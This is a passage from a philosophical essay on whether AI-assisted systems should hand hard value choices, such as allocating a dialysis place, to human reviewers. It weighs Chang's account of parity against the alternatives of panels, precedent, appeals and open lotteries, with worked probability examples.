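The ten dialysis reviewers can't use this defense, because they all serve the same community. If its norms settled how much waiting should count, reviewers who knew and followed them would agree. If the norms leave the matter open, neither the six nor the four can claim to be applying them. For the same reason, the gaps between asylum judges in the same court are hard to defend as reflecting local values.

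One could object that few communities are so uniform. A city hospital may serve several groups with different views about age and family duty, and a reviewer from a patient's own group may understand what is at stake better than her colleagues. That is a good argument for matching reviewers to patients, which a rota doesn't do, but it is strongest when a decision affects only one patient. If the two dialysis patients come from different groups, a reviewer who shares one patient's norms has no obvious right to impose them on the other.

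## Whether it matters that a human is the author of the choice

Even if the reviewer on duty knows nothing that her colleagues don't, and the arguments don't settle the choice between the two dialysis patients, it might still be valuable that a person makes it. The philosopher Ruth Chang makes the most developed case for this in *Human in the Loop!*. She proposes that machines should recognize hard choices and leave them to people, which depends on her unusual account of what makes a choice hard.

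### A fourth way for options to compare

Chang thinks two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this relation parity. Most people assume that if two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good.

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, defends this with the small-improvement argument. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to her. She then adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the improved pie would have to taste better than the sorbet. But she may reasonably find that neither is better even now, in which case the two were never equal. In general terms:

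1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third step. So A and B are not equally good.

A dialysis reviewer could test herself in the same way. If she can't choose between the patients, she can imagine that the first would gain one month more than the file says. If she thought their claims were exactly equal, the extra month should decide the matter. If she is still torn, she didn't think they were equal.

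One could object that the reviewer is just unsure which claim is better, and a month is too little to overcome her doubt. Chang replies that people have the final say on how a dessert tastes to them, so there is no hidden answer to be unsure about. For other choices, Chang thinks we can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. This reply is weaker for the dialysis place, because no reviewer has the final say on whose claim is stronger, and Chang accepts that we need more confidence when the stakes are higher.

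One could also conclude that the pie and the sorbet can't be compared. Chang rejects this because people facing hard choices between careers often conclude, rationally, that they have most reason to take one of them, and she doesn't see how they could if the careers were incomparable. On her account, two options on a par do differ in value, but the difference doesn't favor either. Similarly, a teacher might give a B both to an essay that is original but badly developed and to one that is solid but dull.

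### When a coin toss is allowed

Chang uses this account to separate hard choices from three things people confuse with them. She thinks that in all three, the relation between the options makes it permissible to pick at random. She calls this "intrinsically" permissible, as opposed to permissible for an outside reason such as saving time.

| How the options relate | Why a coin toss is or isn't intrinsically permissible |
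|---|---|
| Uncertainty: we don't know which is better | Permissible, because it is like choosing between two black boxes |
| Incomparability: no comparison holds | Permissible, because rational choice doesn't apply |
| Indeterminacy: a relevant concept is vague | Permissible, because we may sharpen the concept however we like |
| Parity | Never permissible, because the choice is a matter of substance |

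We can also toss a coin between equally good options. The contrast with vagueness is perhaps the least obvious. If it is unclear whether a picture shows a bus, we can settle the matter by deciding what to call a bus. But in the draft paper *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) argues that a court can't decide whether to put a child in foster care by tossing a coin between two precise definitions of the child's best interest.

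When options are on a par, a person can commit to one, which is better than just picking it. Someone choosing between law and philosophy might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. Chang thinks this act of will creates a new reason for her to be a philosopher, in addition to the reasons she already had. She may then have most reason to choose philosophy, although she didn't before. She can create reasons this way only when the reasons she already has are on a par, so she can't make murder reasonable by committing to it.

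She could also drift into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents. Chang counts drifting as rational too, which weakens the contrast with a coin toss. One of Chang's examples is accepting whatever haircut the salon is offering that day. If that is a rational way to settle a hard choice, it is hard to see what would be wrong with tossing a coin over the haircut. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that a coin toss often seems unfitting in a grave choice, but sees nothing wrong with using one to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday.

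Chang's rule also allows drawing lots when there is a reason to do so beyond how the options compare. Fairness may be such a reason when two people compete for one place, because it concerns what the hospital owes them both. Someone choosing her own career doesn't face that consideration. So a hospital could accept everything Chang says about parity and still hold a lottery, especially one as respectful as those Samaha defends.

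### How the machine would hand over the choice

Chang's draft describes a widget factory that uses software to rank job applicants. Arun is more productive, Bing is a more creative colleague, and the software rates them as on a par. The hiring committee reads both files, debates, and commits to productivity on behalf of the firm. It enters this commitment into the software, which gives productivity just enough extra weight to rank Arun ahead without changing earlier rankings. The new weight then affects later applicants. If the committee merely drifts towards Arun, the software records that he got the job but still treats such pairs as hard.

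The committee must really make the commitment. If it only pretends to, and the software gives productivity more weight anyway, the software will rank some later applicants above others when, by the committee's actual values, they are on a par. Chang thinks even a machine that could perfectly predict people's commitments would have to wait for people to make them, because a predicted commitment doesn't create a reason.

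This makes her view the most direct reply to the laundering objection, whose fifth step is that deferral doesn't change how the choice relates to reasons. If the patients' claims are on a par, neither has the stronger case when the file reaches the reviewer. By committing to years of life, the reviewer creates a reason that favors the first patient. A coin can't do that, and neither can a program that counts years of life because someone programmed it to. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, writes that in such choices we are "not detectives but authors". The program's better record at matching reviewers doesn't matter either, since there was no verdict to match until the reviewer made one.

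### Whose reason the reviewer creates

The theory works best when people decide about their own lives. *Hard Choices* argues that people create reasons for themselves by committing. Chang describes committing as a solo activity, unlike promising, which needs somebody else's acceptance. A person can withdraw a commitment the next moment if she can no longer stand behind it. So when the reviewer commits to years of life, she may give herself a reason to choose the first patient. It doesn't follow that the second patient has any reason to accept the result, or that the commitment is in any sense his.

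Chang's worry about machines supports the same conclusion. In an interview with Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she compares machines to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Their choices may be good, but a child who always follows them gives up some of his rational agency. If loving parents can't commit for their child, a stranger on the night shift surely can't commit for the second patient.

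A defender could answer that the patients can't settle the matter themselves, because each would presumably commit to his or her own survival. That is true, and it explains why the hospital needs someone else to decide, but it doesn't show that the reviewer's act of commitment is valuable to the patients. Chang thinks people shape who they are through hard choices. But a reviewer's chance to become someone who stands for years of life would be an odd reason to give a man for losing his dialysis place.

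The next reviewer could make the opposite commitment, and it would be just as good. Chang says that one person may commit to the excitement of philosophy while another in a similar position commits to the security of law, and each then has most reason to follow a different career. This is not a problem for them, since they lead separate lives. The ten reviewers, however, are deciding about the same two patients. The reviewer on duty makes the verdict through her own commitment, but which verdict the patients get still depends on the rota.

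Chang could point out that if the patients' claims were on a par, the hospital did not ignore a stronger claim from the losing patient. This should be some comfort to him, but he could take the same comfort if a lottery had decided between the claims.

The reviewer may also not commit at all. At four in the morning she may drift towards whichever patient's file she read last, and the record would look the same as if she had committed. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, is much harsher about drifting than Chang, and cites Hannah Arendt's view that it can be evil when the stakes are high. If so, a hospital that defers to tired people may be getting the worst kind of human choice. Whether the software should change its weights would also depend on whether she had committed or drifted, and only she could report which.

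### When the first commitment decides later cases

The full version of Chang's design would carry each reviewer's commitment over to later cases. If Monday's reviewer committed the hospital to favoring years of life, the software would give years of life more weight, and a similar pair on Tuesday might no longer count as a hard case. The hospital would then stop contradicting itself from one day to the next.

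But the rota would have more influence over the hospital's policy. Suppose there are a hundred similar pairs of patients, and six in ten reviewers favor the patient with more years to gain. If an independently drawn reviewer decides each pair, those patients will win about 60 times, usually between 55 and 65. If the first reviewer's commitment settles the rest, they will win all hundred with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4. The expected number is the same, but whoever was on shift for the first pair has decided all hundred. Chang accepts that the results depend on the order in which cases arrive, because human values develop through the choices people happen to face. That is plausible for one person's life or a firm's culture, but harder to accept when the order in which files arrived decides who gets dialysis.

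Her example avoids the worst of this because a committee commits the firm after a discussion. The hospital's reviewer decides alone, and nobody has asked her to commit the hospital to anything beyond the current case.

### Disagreement is not the same as parity

The argument so far assumes that the two patients' claims are on a par, but the evidence shows only that the reviewers disagree. Parity is a relation between the claims themselves, so disagreement among reviewers doesn't establish it. If six reviewers think the first patient's claim is clearly better and four think it is clearly worse, none of them finds the choice hard in Chang's sense.

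A group can pass the small-improvement test when none of its members would. Suppose the first patient would gain five more years of life than the second, who has waited three years longer. Six reviewers count a year of waiting as equal to a year of life, so they compare five with three and choose the first patient. The other four count it as two years of life, so they compare five with six and choose the second. If the first patient's gain grows by a month, every reviewer still makes the same choice. The group seems unable to rank the patients even after the small improvement, although every reviewer has an exact ranking.

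Goodman moves too quickly from disagreement to parity. He considers how to make hiring software fair to men and women, and cites a survey with more than twenty-one definitions of algorithmic fairness and a proof that three common conditions for fairness are generally incompatible. He argues that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people can keep disputing it with respectable arguments and without anybody being ignorant or stubborn. He concludes that some of the definitions are on a par. But the proof shows only that a designer has to give something up. One definition might still be better for hiring, even if sensible people keep denying it.

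The mistake matters for any system that would use disagreement to detect parity. Chang argues that some of the variation in sentencing and foster care that Kahneman and his co-authors call noise is not noise, because judges may be aiming at several equally legitimate targets. This may be right for some cases, but the strictest and most generous New York judges in *Refugee Roulette* seem to have disagreed about at least nine in ten Albanian claims, and it is hard to believe that granting and refusing asylum were on a par in all of them. Even where they were, some applicants might not want the outcome to depend on which judge they drew.

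### Whether machines can recognize a hard choice

Goodman thinks parity sets a permanent limit on AI. To train a system, engineers need an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to a single number. One number is always greater than, less than or equal to another, so the function cannot represent options as on a par. A machine also can't learn the right function by watching people, since they may have no settled preference until they choose. Goodman thinks only people can commit, and writes that handing such choices to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

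His example doesn't support deferring individual cases, though. In it, people commit to a definition of fairness when they design the software, which then applies the definition to every applicant. If a hospital set a weight for waiting time in the same way, people would have chosen the policy even though the software decided each case.

Wang examines the technology more closely and describes two problems. The first, the identification problem, is that current AI agents can't tell when a choice is hard. Wang defines hard choices more broadly than Chang does, as all choices in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal.

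Many systems give each objective a weight and add up the results. If waiting has a weight of one, the system would score the first patient two points higher and wouldn't flag the choice as hard. Other systems list every option that the designer can't improve in one respect without making it worse in another. That list would include both dialysis patients, but it would also include both options in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake option is better in one respect. A language model can describe a choice as hard, but Wang regards this as imitating a decision-maker.

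This problem affects the deferral systems described earlier, which hand over cases they are uncertain about. Wang points out that a system split fifty–fifty may lack information or rate the options equal, so its uncertainty doesn't show that the choice is hard. Past verdicts don't help much either, because someone who chose Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking. A record of dialysis decisions is ambiguous in the same way.

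Wang suggests a possible remedy but doesn't test it. The system would contain several models, each with a different permissible set of weights, and would classify a choice as hard when the models disagreed. If one model counts a year of waiting as one year of life and another counts it as two, the dialysis case is hard, and it remains hard with an extra month for the first patient. With an extra two years, the first patient scores higher in both models, by seven to three and seven to six, so the case is no longer hard.

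The same numbers can reflect either a hard choice or a disagreement. If both weights are morally permissible, the split among reviewers is a sign of a hard choice, but if one weight is a mistake, it is a sign that some reviewers are wrong. Counting reviewers can't show which. Wang distinguishes hard choices from disagreement, noting that experts could agree completely about values and all still find a choice hard.

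The resolution problem would remain even if a machine could spot hard choices. To resolve one, in Wang's sense, an agent must form a preference it didn't have before by deliberating, and so change its own objectives. A machine can pick an option at random, but no known system revises its aims as people do. Even programs that adjust their own goals do so within a framework that people designed. Wang isn't sure we should want a system that could revise its aims this way, because it might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

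Deferring to a person avoids this, but Wang doesn't think it is always a good answer. A self-driving car may face many hard choices in one trip, and stopping to ask the driver about each would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Financial trading has a similar problem. Wang adds that people have long accepted ordinary software that doesn't detect hard choices, so it isn't obvious why AI must. These objections are weaker in the dialysis case, where the hospital has time to ask somebody. Wang is concerned with speed and convenience, and doesn't settle which person should answer.

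### Whether people owe one another the decision

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, offers another argument for human authorship, one that doesn't depend on parity. Susienka argues that judges, doctors and citizens owe it to other people to make certain grave decisions about them personally. Someone who faces life in prison, or loses coverage for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in that particular life. Without one, he doesn't get recognition respect, which roughly means taking his standing as a person seriously. Susienka thinks this holds even if a machine would reach the same conclusion as human experts, and that people who hand over such decisions also damage their own dignity, because they stop exercising responsibility for themselves and their society.

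The argument is most persuasive for contested value questions. When a machine is more accurate, a patient might gladly give up some recognition for a better chance of the right answer. When informed people disagree about values rather than facts, the machine doesn't offer that advantage, so the patient gives up less by insisting on a person.

Even so, the appeal to dignity is a poor argument for deferring only some cases. If a system defers a hundred cases and decides nine hundred itself, only a hundred patients get a human decision. The others may have just as much at stake, and their dignity doesn't depend on whether the software classified their cases as easy. If everyone with a life at stake is owed a human decision, the hospital shouldn't let software decide most cases.

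It is also unclear why respect requires the person who takes a patient seriously to also make the decision. A doctor could sit down with the second patient, listen to him, and explain a rule that the hospital board had adopted after long debate. He might feel more respected than if a stranger had read his file for ten minutes and decided against him. Susienka wants the same person to appreciate the stakes, make the decision and communicate it, which has some merit, since a messenger can't change the outcome. But giving a human the job doesn't ensure that she appreciates the stakes, as the bail hearings of under five minutes suggest.

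Susienka's argument gives the hospital a reason to have somebody consider each patient properly. Any of the ten reviewers could do that equally well, whichever patient she chose. The argument therefore counts against the claim that deferring to one reviewer only launders arbitrariness, but the verdict still depends just as much on the rota.

### Three possible authors

The value of authorship depends a great deal on who the author is, and it is most plausible when the person affected decides. Suppose a patient can have treatment that would extend his life but keep him in hospital for much of it, or go home and probably die sooner. These options may well be on a par for him. If a system chose for him by predicting his choice, it would take away his authorship, which Chang has good reason to value, even if the prediction was right. Here the system should defer to him. It doesn't matter that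 another patient would choose differently, because each lives only with his own choice.

A representative of the people affected can have a weaker version of the same claim. Kozlovski extends authorship to companies and societies, including a society's choice between putting the worst off first and putting those who would benefit most first. Chang cites a Finnish law that lets employers choose a member of an underrepresented group among roughly equally qualified applicants, and she reads it as a case where a government could commit a whole country to a value. A public board that committed the hospital to prioritizing years of life could likewise tell the second patient that his community had made this choice. He might have opposed it, but he had a part in the community that made it, and it would apply to everyone.

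Besides having a right to act for the community, the board has to make the commitment itself. If it merely hires ten people and counts the commitment of whoever is on duty, it hasn't committed the hospital to anything.

An unrelated reviewer has the weakest claim. She may think hard about both patients and sincerely stand behind her verdict, which is better than indifference and may meet the duty that Susienka describes. But neither patient made the commitment, and she doesn't make it on behalf of a group that includes them, so her being the author of the choice matters mostly to her. She could become a representative if the board authorized her to commit the hospital and then stood by her choice in later cases, but it would be strange for the board to pick a representative by who was on duty.

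## Whether panels, precedent, appeal or an open lottery would do better

Instead of letting whoever is on duty decide, the hospital could have several reviewers vote, make later reviewers follow earlier verdicts, let the losing patient appeal, or draw lots in public. Each of these changes the role of chance in the verdict, but not all of them reduce it.

### What a bigger panel buys

Suppose the hospital draws a panel from a large pool of reviewers split six to four, and the majority of the panel decides. With three members, the larger camp wins if all three belong to it (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so its chance of winning, q, is 64.8%. Two independently drawn panels disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), just as two single reviewers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the larger camp's share of the pool.

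| Panel size | Larger camp wins | Two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 65% | 46% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 4% |

Three reviewers cost three times as much as one and reduce disagreement by about two percentage points. Panels do a little better in a hospital with only ten reviewers, because nobody can sit on the same panel twice. With those reviewers split six to four, the larger camp would win 67% of the time on panels of three and 83% on panels of seven. It would always win on panels of nine, since leaving out one person can't overturn its majority.

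Panels help least where the question is most contested. When opinion is split nine to one, two people deciding separately disagree 18% of the time, and two panels of three disagree about 5% of the time. When the split is 55 to 45, two panels of 101 would still disagree about a quarter of the time, and when it is even, no panel of any size helps.

People often defend larger panels as more likely to be right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each member is independently more likely than not to be right, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The table uses the same arithmetic, but for Condorcet 0.6 would be each member's chance of being right, whereas in the hospital it is the share of reviewers who care more about years of life. A panel of 101 therefore reliably shows which group of reviewers is larger. A staff survey would show the same thing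 with less work, and software could then apply the answer to every case.

So a large panel makes decisions more repeatable without making them more correct, and the minority view prevails less often. In a hundred similar cases, the patients who have waited longer would win about 40 times before single reviewers and about twice before panels of 101.

### How real panels decide

The calculation also assumes that every member's vote counts equally. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, tested this on 1,739 asylum appeals from 2007 at a Swiss court where three judges issue a joint decision without revealing their votes. In the best-fitting of the several decision models they compared, the chair's view alone settled about 45% of cases and the majority settled the rest. The chair writes the first draft, and colleagues who object have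 to spend time and effort changing it.

They describe two men from Guinea whose appeals came before the same three judges about a month apart. The panel rejected the first appeal with one judge presiding and sent the second back for reconsideration with another presiding, although the cases showed few obvious differences.

If the chair settled 45% of cases in the dialysis hospital too, panels of three would disagree 47% of the time instead of 46%, which would halve an already small improvement.

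Hangartner and colleagues estimate that judges from the main right-wing party would have liked to grant 4.8% of comparable appeals, and Social Democrats 20.3%. Sitting in panels reduced these differences, but another panel would still have decided at least 8.4% of appeals differently. That share is low compared with the American asylum figures, but low grant rates leave less room for disagreement.

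One advantage of the Swiss court over the hospital is that somebody chose its mix of views. Parliament elects the judges, and under an informal rule each party's share of judges should match its share of seats.

Panels may also have benefits that the arithmetic leaves out, because members can share information. According to Forced Migration Review's *Using multi-member panels to tackle RSD complexities* (RSD means refugee status determination), asylum appellants, their lawyers and judges all value teamwork on these cases, while governments have been changing the number of judges to make appeals quicker and cheaper. Discussion should help most when one reviewer knows a fact the others missed, and may help much less when reviewers split six to four because they weigh the same facts differently.

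### What Gibbard proved about picking one person

Choosing a single reviewer at random gives each view a chance in proportion to its support. A theorem in the philosopher Allan Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) supports this approach. Gibbard considered methods in which voters rank a finite set of options, without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. He called a method strategy-proof if no voter can ever improve her expected outcome by submitting a false ranking.

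If there are at least three options, and an option can't win when there is another that every voter prefers, then every strategy-proof method picks one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts her first choice. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein, and economists call the method random dictatorship. The probabilities can be unequal, and one voter can even be certain to be picked. They must be equal only if the method is also required to treat all voters alike.

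A hospital might ask ten reviewers to choose among patients A, B and C. Four put A first, three put B first, and three put C first but prefer B to A. If the patient with the most first places wins, A wins with four. C's supporters can prevent this by pretending to favor B, who would then have six. If the hospital instead draws one reviewer's ballot at random and picks the patient ranked first on it, C's supporters gain nothing by pretending, because it would only move some of C's chance of being picked to B, whom they like less.

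The theorem doesn't apply to the original dialysis case because that case has only two patients. With two options, majority voting is also strategy-proof, since nobody gains by voting for the patient she likes less.

Gibbard called such methods "grossly defective". One defect is that they can't select a compromise that nobody ranks first. Suppose six reviewers rank A first and C last, while four do the opposite. All ten value B at 0.9, on a scale from 0 for their last choice to 1 for their first. Drawing one reviewer at random to decide has an expected value of 0.6 for A's supporters and 0.4 for C's, so everyone would prefer B for certain. But B can't win, because nobody ranks it first. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, the only strategy-proof way to rule out this kind of waste is to let one fixed person decide everything.

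Random dictatorship has a further problem when voters are indifferent between two options, as an undecided reviewer might be. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of the method to such voters remains both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness.

Still, the rota shares two advantages with random dictatorship. A reviewer who decides alone has no reason to disguise her opinion, and patients whose claims rest on waiting don't lose every time. The second advantage depends on who works when. If the hospital defers most of its cases at night, and the four reviewers who favor waiting work most of the night shifts, they will decide far more than 40% of the cases. The second advantage is also a matter of fairness between reviewers, and a patient might reasonably ask why a view's influence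 on his treatment should depend on how many of ten employees hold it.

### Following the first verdict, or appealing against it

Precedent would make later verdicts agree with earlier ones, but the first verdict may have depended on who happened to be on duty. As with the commitments in Chang's design, whoever decided the first pair of patients would then have decided all the similar pairs after it.

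The hospital can avoid this by having all ten reviewers meet for the first case, vote on how much weight to give waiting time, and publish the result as a rule for later cases. That takes ten reviews, whereas deciding a hundred similar cases one at a time takes a hundred. The four who lost the vote will still object, but they won't be able to say the result depended on who was on duty. Someone will also have to judge which later cases are similar enough for the rule to apply, and a reviewer who dislikes the rule will tend to find differences.

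Peters's *Foolish Consistency* rejects the argument that equality justifies precedent, which here would mean that Tuesday's patients deserve the same treatment as Monday's. His doubt has some force in this case. If Monday's reviewer gave too little weight to waiting, repeating the mistake on Tuesday does not benefit Tuesday's patient.

How much an appeal helps depends on its rules. Suppose the loser always appeals and one fresh reviewer decides the case again. The first patient still wins 60% of the time, because only the second reviewer's opinion counts. The hospital has paid for two reviews, and the outcome still depends on who happens to conduct the second. If the second reviewer can overturn only unreasonable verdicts, she will uphold whatever the first one decided, since both answers are reasonable.

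A better design brings in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. It gives the same results as a panel of three but takes about 2.5 reviews on average, because the first two agree 52% of the time. It also records the disagreement where the patients can see it.

In American federal appeals courts, which combine appeal with precedent, a three-judge panel's published ruling generally binds later panels in the same circuit. Hasday objected to drawing panels at random partly for this reason. He argued that the system makes the law less predictable and sometimes produces ideologically extreme rulings, besides making individual results depend on luck. In a court of ten judges split six to four, the smaller camp has a majority on 40 of the 120 possible panels, so a third of random draws could let it set the rule for the whole circuit.

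A chief judge who picks the panel can make it reflect the whole court, but can also tilt the result. Hasday (2018), in *The Rank-Order Method for Appellate Subset Selection*, calls outlier panels and this kind of gaming the "fatal flaws" of the two usual methods. He would use the parties' own rankings of the judges to bring each decision as close as possible to what the court's average panel would decide. This is attractive if most judges are moderate, but in a court with two firm camps, the average panel sides with the larger one. Hasday's method would then treat the smaller camp roughly as a panel of 101 does.

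### What consistency costs

The legal scholar Stephen Legomsky thinks people shocked by inconsistent verdicts may choose a remedy that is worse than the inconsistency. His *Learning to live with unequal justice* responds to the asylum figures in *Refugee Roulette*. He accepts that the disparities are large and unjust, but he expects them to last as long as judges are human, asylum stirs strong feelings, and legislatures can't foresee every case.

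He sorts the possible remedies by their benefits and drawbacks. Quotas for how many claims a judge may grant, or punishments for judges who stray from the average, might make verdicts much more consistent, but he considers them especially bad ideas because judges would lose their independence. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) reports his fear that politicians would react by firing the outliers. He also lists worthwhile but marginal improvements, including larger panels, more detailed rules, wider review on appeal, binding written opinions and publishing each judge's approval rate.

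Legomsky's main argument is weaker for the hospital. An asylum judge needs independence partly because the government is a party to the case and often wants to win. A hospital board that tells its reviewers how much a year of waiting counts is arguably doing its job, and it isn't pressuring them to favor a particular patient. A quota would be different, because a reviewer who had to give six places in ten to patients with more years to gain would start looking at her running total instead of the files.

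### Admitting that it is a lottery

The hospital could also keep the role of chance and be open about it. If it published the odds and drew a name in front of witnesses, people reading the record would no longer have reason to think the merits had decided the case. The draw would also protect patients from a reviewer's prejudices, and patients whose cases came up on the same shift would not win or lose together because of who was on duty.

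Samaha thinks lotteries make most sense when people have equally strong claims to something that can't be divided. The classic example is a place in an overcrowded lifeboat. In 1842, an American judge told a jury that drawing lots there puts people with equal rights on an equal footing. The legal philosopher Edmond Cahn disagreed, arguing that if nobody volunteers to die, everyone should die together. A lottery may also be kinder to the people in charge. Passengers may feel like murderers if they vote on whom to throw overboard, but drawing lots can let them feel that they made the best of a terrible situation.

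Claims can seem equal because the decision-maker is indifferent, because the information that would separate them is missing or too expensive, or because the claims differ in ways she can't rank. The goal itself may also be unsettled, as it is at the hospital.

From 1960 to 1987, by contrast, the US government used lotteries to hand out some of its oil and gas leases. Many winners couldn't drill and sold their leases to companies that could. Samaha finds it hard to see why an auction wouldn't have been better, because the lottery ignored relevant differences between the applicants. A dialysis case with a nine-to-one split looks more like the oil leases than the lifeboat.

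If a hospital replaced its reviewers with a draw, nobody could challenge the result, nobody would notice a patient who will soon be unable to travel, and the staff would have less reason to look hard for a good answer. The hospital could avoid most of these problems by having reviewers study the case first and holding a draw only if they can't agree.

Suppose two reviewers decide each case separately, and the hospital tosses a fair coin when they disagree. The first patient wins outright with probability 0.36 and wins by the toss with probability 0.24, for a total of 0.6. In general, if p is the probability that a reviewer favours the first patient, the total is p² + p(1 − p) = p. Every patient has the same chance as under a rota with one reviewer, but the coin toss makes the role of chance visible in 48% of cases. Some of it stays hidden, because in 16% of cases both reviewers come from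 the smaller camp and their agreement looks more solid than it is.

Before tossing the coin, the hospital should check that the patients can't share the place or take turns, that no authorized body has already set a rule, and that the reviewers still disagree after telling each other everything they know. Even then, their disagreement wouldn't show that the claims are equal. The hospital would be holding a lottery because it refuses to take sides between two reasonable views, which is harder to defend than holding one because the claims are tied.

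If the hospital considers the patients' claims equal, a lottery should give each patient a 50% chance. Odds of 60 to 40 make sense only if the aim is to give each view among the staff a chance proportional to its support, because having more supporters doesn't make a patient's claim stronger.

A lottery also has to be random in practice. SCAN's *Are panels really random* (2017) quotes the legal scholar Marin Levy, who studied five American appeals courts and interviewed thirty-five judges and senior administrators. She found that strictly random panels were "a myth", because the people who made the calendars also considered things like collegiality and efficiency. Some of this may be harmless, and Levy argues in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2017) that there can be valid reasons to depart from randomness. Samaha mentions a worse case, in an Ohio court where an official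 who took bribes had apparently corrupted the random assignment of cases. A public draw has the modest advantage of being easier to check than a rota.

### Letting software pick or assist the humans

Newer deferral systems choose among several reviewers, and Mao and colleagues offer methods with mathematical guarantees for training them to do so. If a hospital used the majority's answer as the correct label, its system would learn to send contested cases to the six reviewers who favor years of life. The verdicts would be very consistent, and the other four reviewers would gradually stop seeing such cases.

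Dang and colleagues' system contains an actual lottery. Because it gets feedback only on the option it chose, it occasionally has to try the others. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but with some probability it picks at random among all the possible answers and available reviewers. If that probability were 10%, with two answers and ten reviewers, random picks would send a little under 1% of cases to each of the twelve options, regardless of its score. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the system's average shortfall against the best rule of its type shrinks towards zero. Their basic upper bound on that shortfall halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. Some of the dialysis patients would therefore be assigned a reviewer at random so that the software could learn.

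Jury learning, by contrast, keeps the disagreement. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a case, and the operator then chooses what kinds of people should sit on a simulated jury. Simulating 101 jurors takes hardly more computing than simulating three, so it is easy to make verdicts repeatable. But the result depends on who the operator seats. In the finding cited earlier, changing the jury altered 14% of verdicts on toxic comments. Somebody at least has to choose the mix of views, and the hospital could publish that choice. The jurors are only predictions, though, and can't learn anything from meeting a patient.

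Software can also help real people deliberate. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects a group's opinions, drafts a statement that all the members might accept, and revises it after they criticize it. This seems more useful for writing a general rule than for deciding one case. Ten reviewers might accept a statement that both waiting and survival matter without agreeing on which of two patients should get the only place. A skillfully worded consensus statement could hide that disagreement better than a single reviewer's reasons do.

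The EU's AI Act has a simpler safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the rule disproportionate. The rule is a good idea for a factual question. If each checker wrongly confirms one bad match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only one bad match in a hundred.

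Requiring two reviewers to agree works less well for value questions. Two dialysis reviewers would both choose the first patient 36% of the time and both choose the second 16% of the time. In the other 48% of cases they would disagree, and there would be no verdict. Having no verdict is a safe default when the alternative is arresting the wrong person, but leaving a dialysis place empty helps neither patient.

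### The options side by side

The figures below assume a large pool with a six-to-four split. The second column gives the chance that rerunning the procedure from scratch would produce a different verdict, and the third gives the share of verdicts that go to the patient the smaller camp favors.

| Option | Different verdict on a rerun | Smaller camp's share | Openness about chance | Cost per case |
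|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer by rota | 48% | 40% | Low unless the hospital publishes the split | One review |
| Panel of 3 | 46% | 35% | Better if the votes are public | Three reviews |
| Panel of 101 | 4% | 2% | Little chance left to disclose | 101 reviews |
| Precedent from one reviewer | 48% for the first case, then almost none | All or nothing | Low | One review, then checks for similarity |
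| Appeal to one fresh reviewer | 48% | 40% | Shows some of the disagreement | Two reviews |
| Two reviewers, then a coin | 48% | 40% | High when they disagree | Two reviews |
| Open lottery at 60 to 40 | 48% | 40% | Complete | A check of the facts and a draw |
| Open lottery at even odds | 50% | 50% | Complete | A check of the facts and a draw |
| Routing trained on majority labels | Almost none | Almost none | Low | One review, plus training |
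| Large simulated jury | Almost none | Depends on the jury's makeup | High if the makeup is public | Cheap after training |
| Assisted deliberation | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on whether it records dissent | Time from every participant |
| Two-person check | No verdict in 48% of cases | 31% of the verdicts reached | Shows the disagreement | Two reviews |

When a procedure decides each case independently, the second and third columns determine each other. If the smaller camp wins a share m of the cases, two runs disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). So if the smaller camp gets 40% of the verdicts, two runs disagree 48% of the time, whichever such procedure the hospital uses.

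Over many cases, a hospital could avoid this trade-off by publishing a schedule that reserved four places in every ten for the patients who had waited longest. Each view would apply to a fixed share of places, and anyone could predict how the hospital would fill the next one. But whether a particular patient got dialysis would depend on which kind of place was available when he needed it.
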